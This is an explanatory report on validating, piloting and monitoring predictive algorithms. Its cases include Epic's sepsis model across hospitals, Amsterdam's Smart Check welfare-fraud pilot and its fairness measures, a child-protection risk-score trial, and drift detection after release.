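Some of the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 came from the definition of sepsis rather than the change of hospital. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis but had predicted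 "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians." Because the Michigan test changed both the place and the target, the drop doesn't measure the effect of either alone.

The model's performance also varied by hospital. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine hospitals in a single study. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sicker patients often have abnormal readings even without sepsis, which may make sepsis harder to detect.

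The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly in emergency departments. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested it in two Houston emergency departments, whose mostly Hispanic and Black patients probably differed from those Epic had used to develop it. Counting only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, they found that the model had a detection rate of 14.7% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 7.6%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had started.

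A higher threshold would have reduced false positives, as Epic said in its reply to the Michigan study, quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the model would then have missed even more patients with sepsis than the 67% it missed in the study, and its AUROC would still have been 0.63.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) in four health systems. To compare them fairly, they found the threshold at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases in each one:

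| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for a 60% detection rate | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases starting in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Michigan's low PPV follows from the other figures. For every 10,000 encounters:

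- 410 involve sepsis (4.1%), and the model flags 246 of them (60%).
- 9,590 don't involve sepsis, and the model wrongly flags about 1,630 of them (17%).
- The PPV is 246 / (246 + 1,630) = 13%.

About seven out of eight flagged patients at Michigan didn't develop sepsis. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had the best AUROC but a lower PPV (the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis) than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and MetroHealth's specificity had stayed the same, its PPV would have been about 50%.

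The thresholds show why a hospital shouldn't copy another hospital's settings. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would get no alert for a patient whose score peaked at 20, and its detection rate would fall below 60%. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognizing sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than the more complex sepsis that develops in the hospital. This would fit the higher AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where more cases started in the emergency department.

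The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning for about 42% of all sepsis patients there (60% of the remaining 70%). At Emory, where the exclusion removed only 10%, the figure was about 54%.

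All four health systems had tuned the model before using it, so the study tested four slightly different models, each in a new period at the place it was tuned for. It can't show how the untuned model would perform. Doctors could also see the alerts. If an alert led them to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, it would have helped make its own prediction come true. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring.

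Version 2 outperformed version 1 on every measure in all four systems. Version 1's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPVs from 7% to 14%. Yet Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using version 1, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2.

The choice of sepsis definition still makes a large difference. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a tuned version 2 on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used, even though the patients and scores were identical each time. That range is almost as wide as the one across the four health systems, so testers need to choose one definition before they attribute a difference in performance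 to the hospital.

### Counting patients or predictions

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays five days gets 480 of them. Most studies reduce these to one number per patient. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared that approach with an hour-by-hour assessment, using the untuned version 2 on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. With each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%. In the hour-by-hour assessment, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

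The first method overstates the model's performance because it relies on knowing who later developed sepsis and when. For a patient who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay. Suppose a patient has a high score on Monday, recovers, and has another on Thursday morning, a few hours before sepsis begins. The method counts Thursday's alert as a success and ignores Monday's false alarm. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, so the model has less time to raise a false alarm about them.

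Other studies of version 2 found a much smaller drop. At Mass General Brigham the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.84, and in the four health systems it fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.75–0.85, counting sepsis within 12 hours. Those models were tuned, unlike the one at Tufts. The Tufts team also calculated performance separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged it. If the other teams pooled all hours, their AUROCs may be higher partly because their models gave higher scores early in the stay, when most sepsis occurs. The 0.62 is a reason to be careful about how performance is calculated, but it isn't a good estimate of how the model performs everywhere.

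The right way to count depends on what staff do with an alert. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 if sepsis at any time in the stay counted. Four to eight might be acceptable if an alert adds a patient to a watchlist, but 21 to 35 is a heavy burden if every alert interrupts a nurse. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce this burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell further, to 0.53, possibly because early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts.

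### Why equal test scores can hide different models

A model can pass a held-out test by using a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the outcome in the available data but not necessarily elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fractures with non-fractures in patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the type of scanner, the urgency of the order and other details of hospital routine, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The held-out test did not reveal this because its images contained the same shortcuts as the training images.

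Shortcuts also explain how two models with equal scores can behave very differently in a new place. In an invented example, a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of other patients. One model uses the appearance of the lungs, and it detects 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. Another uses only signs of the portable machine and has the same detection and false positive rates. At a second hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the first model may do as well as before, but the second flags every patient.

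Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and test score don't determine which of several very different models the developer ends up with. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) cites work by McCoy, Min and Linzen on language models that had similar test scores but varied greatly in how well they generalized. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) showed that standard training can lead even very simple models to rely on shortcuts in two separate ways, so fixing one may not fix the other.

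### Failures inside a good average

Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on new data too, a pattern called "accuracy on the line" that reassured many researchers. However, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the pattern can reverse for a large part of the new data. A hospital therefore can't safely choose a model only because it scores best on familiar data.

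Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on data from one setting. The researchers record each model's accuracy in that setting and which cases from a new setting it gets right. Software then searches for a group of new cases, of a chosen size, on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy in the original setting. A correlation near 1 means that models that do better in the original setting also do better on those cases, and a negative correlation means that they tend to do worse. The researchers measured the final correlation on models they had not used in the search.

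For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four datasets to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Over all the new images, the correlation was 0.86. On a group of 55,000 of them, it was −0.60. The other 16,000 or so images must therefore have produced the whole of the reassuring trend. These are the largest groups the researchers found with a clearly negative correlation (about −0.3 or lower):

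| New data | Cases | Largest group with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides from one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Wildlife photos from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

A search this flexible might find reversals by chance, so the researchers ran several checks. Groups of cases picked at random kept the positive correlation. The cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficult images alone don't explain the reversals. The chest X-ray reversal was weaker but still present when the models used for the search and for the check had different designs. The groups also made some medical sense, as chest X-ray models that were better overall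 did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest area.

In MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the model with the best average performance could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. The published correlations support the weaker claim that models with better averages tended to do worse on those cases. They don't show that the top model came last. The researchers did not find this pattern in models that combine images and text and had no specific training for these tasks, but those models may already have been trained on the public datasets.

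Few hospitals could train 1,800 models to repeat this analysis. But a hospital choosing among three products can run all three on its own patients and compare their performance for each condition and patient group, instead of buying the one with the best average.

### Conditions nobody foresaw

New test data can contain the same shortcuts as the old data. In the invented pneumonia example, the faulty model would get another excellent score at a second hospital that also kept its portable machine for the sickest patients. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues found this problem in models that answer questions about a text (*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, 2025). They ranked popular models by accuracy on five datasets from other sources, and separately by how much their accuracy dropped when five known shortcuts stopped working.

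If the new datasets were good at exposing shortcuts, the two rankings should agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the ordinary held-out test scored 0.70. Three of the new datasets scored slightly higher, but the other two scored only 0.25 and 0.09. Models trained on the new datasets relied on the same types of shortcut. The study could check only known shortcuts, so it can't show how well any of the datasets would reveal an unknown one.

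Using a new dataset to choose among models can also make it unreliable as a test of the chosen model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested ways of removing shortcuts from image models and found that the scores used to pick the best version were much too optimistic. In one task with photos of celebrities, the version with the best score was not the best version. Some groups had so few images that a model could get them right by luck. If a developer repairs a model after it fails at a second hospital, the repaired model needs to be tested at a third hospital.

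It makes sense to choose test sites for their differences as well as their number. A developer of a sepsis model might test it at a cancer center, a small rural hospital and a hospital that is slow to run blood counts, then report the worst result along with the average. The developer can also test a few more conditions by altering records, for example by delaying laboratory results.

Even this can cover only the kinds of change testers think of or that have already happened somewhere. No hospital records from 2018 could have shown how a model would handle COVID-19 patients. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good results in dozens of places wouldn't guarantee good results in the next one, and they recommend a local test before use and monitoring afterwards. A developer can also withhold scores in conditions where the model hasn't worked or hasn't been tested. Epic's advice about the first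 hour is one such rule, based on unstable scores in its own tests. Such a rule prevents some bad predictions, but the hospital then needs another way to catch cases among unscored patients. At Michigan, those patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

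## Trial runs and pilots in the real decision process

An algorithm can do well on stored records from a dozen hospitals or benefit offices before anyone has used it to make a decision, but those records can't show what staff will do with its flags. Suppose a benefits agency's investigators can make 100 home visits a week, and a new algorithm flags 150 claims a week. After eight weeks, 400 claimants are waiting, and the last of them will wait another month, perhaps without payments. The algorithm's detection rate doesn't reflect this backlog because it doesn't depend on how many investigators the agency has.

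Staff may also trust a score too much or refuse to use it. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* warns that both reactions make it hard to separate a tool's performance from that of its users. Rules also determine some decisions, so a more accurate model wouldn't change them. In one Colorado county, child-protection workers have to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child's risk score is low, and they can't investigate an allegation outside the legal definition of abuse or neglect even if the score is high.

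### From silent trial to full use

An organization can introduce an algorithm in stages that gradually expose more people to its mistakes. The stopping conditions below are examples, and the organization would need to set numerical thresholds for them beforehand.

| Stage | What to record | How long to run | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Every score and when it arrived, missing inputs, what staff decided without it, the outcome | Until the smallest important group has enough true cases | Results miss the pass mark for any group, or scores arrive too late to use |
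| Expert review without consequences | Experts' verdicts on flagged cases and a random sample of unflagged ones, and how often two experts disagree | Until the verdicts give a usefully narrow estimate | Too many flags are wrong, or experts can't agree on what a correct flag is |
| Limited pilot with a comparison group | Who saw the score, what they did, time spent, delays, complaints, outcomes in both groups | Until it reaches a sample size set in advance and appeals have finished | Someone suffers serious harm, the queue exceeds a limit, or too many innocent people face investigation |
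| Staged expansion | The same measures for each new office | Until each step has produced results | An office falls outside the limits that the pilot met |

A silent trial can catch a broken model before it affects anyone's care. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants whose AUROC fell from 0.90 at first to 0.50 on live patients. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had shifted. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two more silent datasets. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends also using this stage to compare groups of patients and to try difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants.

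Hospitals have little guidance on how to run a silent trial. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed research published up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies of medical AI after development that met their criteria. They cite another 2026 review, by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that silent trials vary widely in terminology and reporting and that no formal guidance exists. One of the 18 studies reported a probable case of automation bias, which is relying too readily on an algorithm's output. A silent trial can't reveal this bias because the people making decisions never see the output.

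The length of a trial should depend on the number of cases. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 claims a month and 7% involve an overpayment, or 140 true cases a month. Measuring a detection rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points takes 246 true cases, or less than two months of claims. For a group that makes 10% of the claims, the same precision would take nearly 18 months. The agency could accept a margin of 10 points for that group and finish in under five months. With either margin, it would also need to check unflagged claims at random.

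A pilot needs a comparison group from the same months, because applicants, staffing and rules change over time. It also needs a record of errors. None of the six studies in *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a 2025 review, reported whether any errors arose from the model's advice, a malfunction or a user's mistake.

A successful pilot doesn't guarantee success at full scale. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how judges' responses to risk scores might depend on how many "high risk" predictions they have already seen. Workload may matter too, since staff who have time to consider every flag carefully when a pilot covers a tenth of cases may not when there are ten times as many. This is a good reason to expand in steps.

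### A trial in which staff changed the result

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on a pilot with a comparison group in a Colorado county. Teams of child-protection workers there meet every weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the estimated risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. They saw no score for the other families. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

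Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. In an earlier trial elsewhere, the researchers had assigned the tool by team and day, so families with repeated reports became more likely to receive a score. That would have made it harder to compare what later happened to the children in each group.

The teams investigated about the same share of families with and without the scores, but children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Workers with scores had shifted investigations toward children whose hospital records later showed more signs of harm, and these were not simply the children with the highest scores. The model used family history but had no information about the new allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score helped workers spend less effort looking up that history and more on what had changed in the family.

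On stored data, the model had an AUROC of 0.76 for predicting foster care. Nobody could have predicted from that figure how using the model would affect injuries, because that depended on how workers combined the score with information the model lacked.

The evidence for the benefit is promising but not firm. The fall in injuries had a p-value of 0.068. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), but the researchers had specified only the six components in advance, not the index. The trial found no clear effect on later reports or foster care placements. Grimon and Mills also conclude that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone, but they had to rely on a simulation because they couldn't legally or practically let the algorithm decide.

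In the courts, judges' responses have mostly weakened the effect of risk scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which pretrial risk scores had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behavior, although Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. The paper also describes Virginia's introduction of risk scores for sentencing, where judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety didn't appear.

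### Smart Check before the pilot

Amsterdam tested its welfare algorithm, Smart Check, in several of these stages. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants for social assistance and find problems in a larger share of the cases it did investigate. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening from caseworkers, who picked out suspicious applications. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

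Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label depended partly on the caseworker's judgment.

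For its first realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

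Amsterdam also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few organizations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. By then the city had done far more than Rotterdam or the French benefits agency CNAF, neither of which had tested its model for bias.

### Four measures of fairness

Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants as percentages. Converted into counts, they come to roughly this for every 1,000 people in each group:

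| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Missed | 261 | 243 |
| Correctly left alone | 393 | 226 |

The same counts give four different answers to the question of whether the model is fair:

| Measure | What should be equal across groups | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of people flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
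| False discovery rate (1 minus the PPV) | Of the people flagged, the share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Of everyone in the group, the share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of the people who should be left alone, the share wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, is worse for Dutch applicants.

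Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share, which spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. An agency can calculate this share by checking only the people it flagged, while the false positive rate also depends on the truth about unflagged people, which is often unknown because of selective labels.

The measures conflict because the recorded base rates differ. Per 1,000 applicants in each group, 470 Dutch and 597 non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating, leaving 530 and 403 who should not have been investigated. If the city met its goal exactly and wrongly flagged 150 people per 1,000 in each group, the false positive rate would be 150 / 530 = 28% for Dutch applicants and 150 / 403 = 37% for non-Dutch applicants. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch people would still be more likely to face an investigation.

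Choosing another measure only moves the problem. Suppose the model detected half of the investigation-worthy cases in each group and 36% of its flags were wrong in each group:

- Dutch: 235 correct flags would come with about 132 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 132 / 530 = 25%.
- Non-Dutch: 299 correct flags would come with about 168 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 168 / 403 = 42%.

A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between the groups at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it compares reducing bias to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one kind always increases another. A perfect model would wrongly flag nobody in either group, but it would still fail statistical parity because it would flag 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants.

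The base rates may be wrong because they come from decisions by city staff, who may have judged one group more harshly. They are also far above the 7% rate at which caseworkers flagged people in practice, so these cases were probably not a typical mix of applicants.

### Reweighting and the 2023 pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Among investigation-worthy applications, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for the other applications. This weakened the link the model could learn between nationality and recorded problems.

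On past applications, the repair made the false positive shares of the Western and non-Western groups almost equal. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city hadn't looked at. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against narrower groups, such as migrant women.

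Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city said in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that Smart Check was more effective than staff and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists these advantages, although it marks the algorithm as out of use.

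The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check increased the number of investigations, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'. The bias had also reversed. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, since cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. Nobody has explained that convincingly, though the model, the applicants or the investigators' judgments could each have contributed.

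Chance may have contributed too. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the algorithm wrongly flagged 12.2% of them and 10% of the men. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about −1 to 5 percentage points, so the true gap could be zero. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would have been roughly enough to reach that number at the pilot's pace.

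### The missing comparison

The city's own account of the results, on a project page at Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable. It reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. These improvements are hard to check because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so any comparison with the old method has to rely on earlier applications. The page also reports that the analysis of bias was inconclusive, which is consistent with the small sample.

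The Pulitzer Center's article instead describes a human reviewing the same applications as the algorithm. The register may explain the difference, since it describes an employee checking each application after Smart Check had labeled it investigation-worthy. That check is a useful safeguard, but an employee who already knows the label can't show which applications caseworkers would have picked without it.

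The city could have sent half of the applications, chosen at random, to the algorithm and the other half to caseworkers. Investigators could then have examined the flagged cases from both halves without knowing whether the algorithm or a caseworker had flagged them. With about 800 applications in each half, the city could have fairly compared how many investigations each method led to and what share of them found a problem, but it could have compared bias only roughly.

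Sources also disagree about when the pilot ran and when the project ended. The city's page dates the pilot from April to August 2023, but Lighthouse Reports says it started in June, and the register lists its end as July. Alderman Rutger Groot Wassink announced in late November 2023 that the project would not continue, and the city council agreed on April 17, 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in "the fall of 2024", nearly a year after the reporting began. The reporters made their first request in January 2023, so "2024" is almost certainly a mistake for 2023.

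According to the city's page, the alderman stopped Smart Check because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot, however large, could have provided that certainty. A usable stop rule would have specified the largest acceptable gap between groups and the number of applications needed to measure it.

### Did testing work, or was the idea wrong?

Smart Check can be read as a case in which testing worked. The model had passed its tests on past applications, but the pilot exposed its problems, and the city stopped after a few months. By then it had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. On this view, other cities should test just as openly and run a better pilot. In October 2023, the city government had acknowledged the risk of bias but called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

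De Zwart thinks the city should have dropped Smart Check before the pilot. He argued that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He also questions whether a government may legitimately use data on past behavior to judge what people will do. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, had asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the project after removing some inputs, including age.

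Amnesty International (2023) considers it virtually impossible to build algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination. Its *Automating Suspicion* (2026) adds that risk profiling harms other rights, including privacy, social security and the presumption of innocence. Better error rates wouldn't answer that objection, because it applies even to people the algorithm assesses correctly.

Bias alone is a weaker argument against Smart Check, because Amsterdam went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, says that going back to it was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

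The pilot is good evidence that the city was right not to expand this version of Smart Check. It can't establish whether a better version would have outperformed the caseworkers, and no pilot can settle whether a city should profile applicants at all. A city should decide that before the first stage, when stopping is easiest. Amsterdam's council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to assistance but haven't applied.

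### A hiring process audited from end to end

Smart Check was one step in a longer process, and the other steps can also create unequal outcomes. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited seven stages of recruitment at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. An analyst there turns an employer's requirements into search terms and filters, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst chooses a shortlist for the employer. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

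Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the audit found large gaps within the process:

| Shortlisting rate | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% |

In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates the search matched but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. A test of the search software alone would have missed the drop at shortlisting. The data also contained nobody aged 55 or over, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labor force. Employers' requirements or analysts' searches may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the dataset.

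Galdón-Clavell presents these results as evidence of what an audit misses when it covers only the model. The real estate figures are convincing, but breaking down the results by salary and working hours would have revealed several of the other gaps without a full audit of the process. The hiring figures should also be treated with caution, because the agency doesn't systematically collect outcomes after it sends a shortlist.

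The audit can't determine how much of each gap came from the software, the analysts or the candidates. The auditors had no data on qualifications or experience, and neither they nor the agency could see how TalentClue matches and ranks people. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of when they do. If the agency logged every search, with the filters used and the profiles returned, it could check when analysts use those filters.

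## Monitoring after release

A pilot lasts a few months, but an organization may use an algorithm for years while the applicants, forms and rules around it change. Monitoring means recording what the algorithm does over that time, comparing the record with what the organization expected, and acting on the differences.

### Records, readers and actions

The log should let someone reconstruct any decision. For each case, it should record the model version and threshold, the inputs as they arrived, the score, when staff saw it, what they did, and the outcome, including any appeal. It should also record where the request for a score came from. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) warns that staff may use a model built for hospital inpatients on outpatients. Data on race, sex and other group traits should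 be kept in a separate file that only the monitoring team can open.

Without such a log, an organization may be unable to trace harm afterwards. Big Brother Watch makes this complaint about UK police face searches.

Someone also has to read the results. Feng and colleagues assign alarms to a quality assurance team, which looks for the cause and decides whether to change the model or the data feeding it. Vadlamani and colleagues add that fixes to a live system are usually too urgent for full retraining. The organization therefore needs a fallback, such as returning to manual selection, and the team needs the authority to use it. This is how an agency that picks housing-benefit claims to investigate might set up its alarms (the numbers are invented):

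| Check | How often | Example of an alarm | Who reads it | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Daily | Blank incomes rise from 2% to 15% of claims | Data engineers | Hold the affected scores and sort those claims by hand |
| Scores | Weekly | The high-risk band exceeds 25% of claims | Quality team, head of investigations | Find out which inputs moved, and cap the number of flags |
| Outcomes | Monthly | Too many investigations find nothing wrong | Quality team | Recheck a sample, then raise the threshold or suspend the algorithm |
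| Groups | Quarterly | One group's false positive rate passes its limit | Quality team, equality officer | Stop acting on flags for that group until the team finds the cause |
| Complaints and appeals | As they arrive | One serious harm, or several successful appeals for the same reason | Appeals staff | Review the case within days and search the log for similar ones |

### Checks on inputs and scores

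Input checks are the fastest because they don't depend on outcomes. Software can count blank fields, impossible values, new codes and late data deliveries every day. A jump in blank income fields the morning after the agency introduces a new form probably means the form is faulty, and an engineer can fix it before it harms many claimants.

The next check compares the scores with those from an earlier period. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The team sorts scores into bands, calculates each band's share of cases in both periods, and adds up this quantity over all the bands:

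(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

| Score band | Old share | New share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 × ln(1) | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift. The shift here is minor by that rule, yet the high-risk band has grown by half. If the agency receives 2,000 claims a month, the band now holds 600 instead of 400. Investigators who could just keep up before will fall another 200 claims behind every month.

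The rule of thumb also ignores the number of cases. With 2,000 claims, chance would almost never move a band from 20% to 30%, but with 50 claims it would produce a PSI of 0.06 or more about one time in five. An agency can avoid both problems by setting a limit on the size of the high-risk band, based on how many cases its investigators can handle.

### A changed mix of people

Some software checks each new case and flags any that look unlike the data the developers used. It can catch a corrupted X-ray, but it misses changes in how often each kind of ordinary case appears. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) showed this with images of handwritten digits, using a detector set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images. When the original data contained no fives, the detector flagged 80% of the fives in the new data. When the original data contained all ten digits and every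 new image was a five, it flagged only 4%, no more than the expected false alarms.

No single five was unusual in the second case. Similarly, if nearly all of a hospital's new patients are over 80, each may still resemble someone in the test data. Koch and colleagues found that statistical tests on whole batches of images could detect this kind of change, such as a growing share of tissue slides from a hospital where the model performed worse.

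Their follow-up, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), extended the work to photographs of the retina. It recommended training a second model to tell old images from new ones, then testing it on images it hasn't seen. If the second model does clearly better than chance, the two batches differ; otherwise, the test has found no change. The test requires no diagnoses, so a hospital can run it long before patients' outcomes are known. Staff still have to work out what changed and whether it matters, since a new mix of patients may do no harm.

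### Control charts and false alarms

Checking every month creates many chances for a false alarm, just as comparing many groups does. With an ordinary 5% test each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 71%, even if nothing has changed. To limit this, control charts plot a statistic over time against a limit, which the team sets to keep false alarms rare over the whole period. Feng and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm over 4,000 patients.

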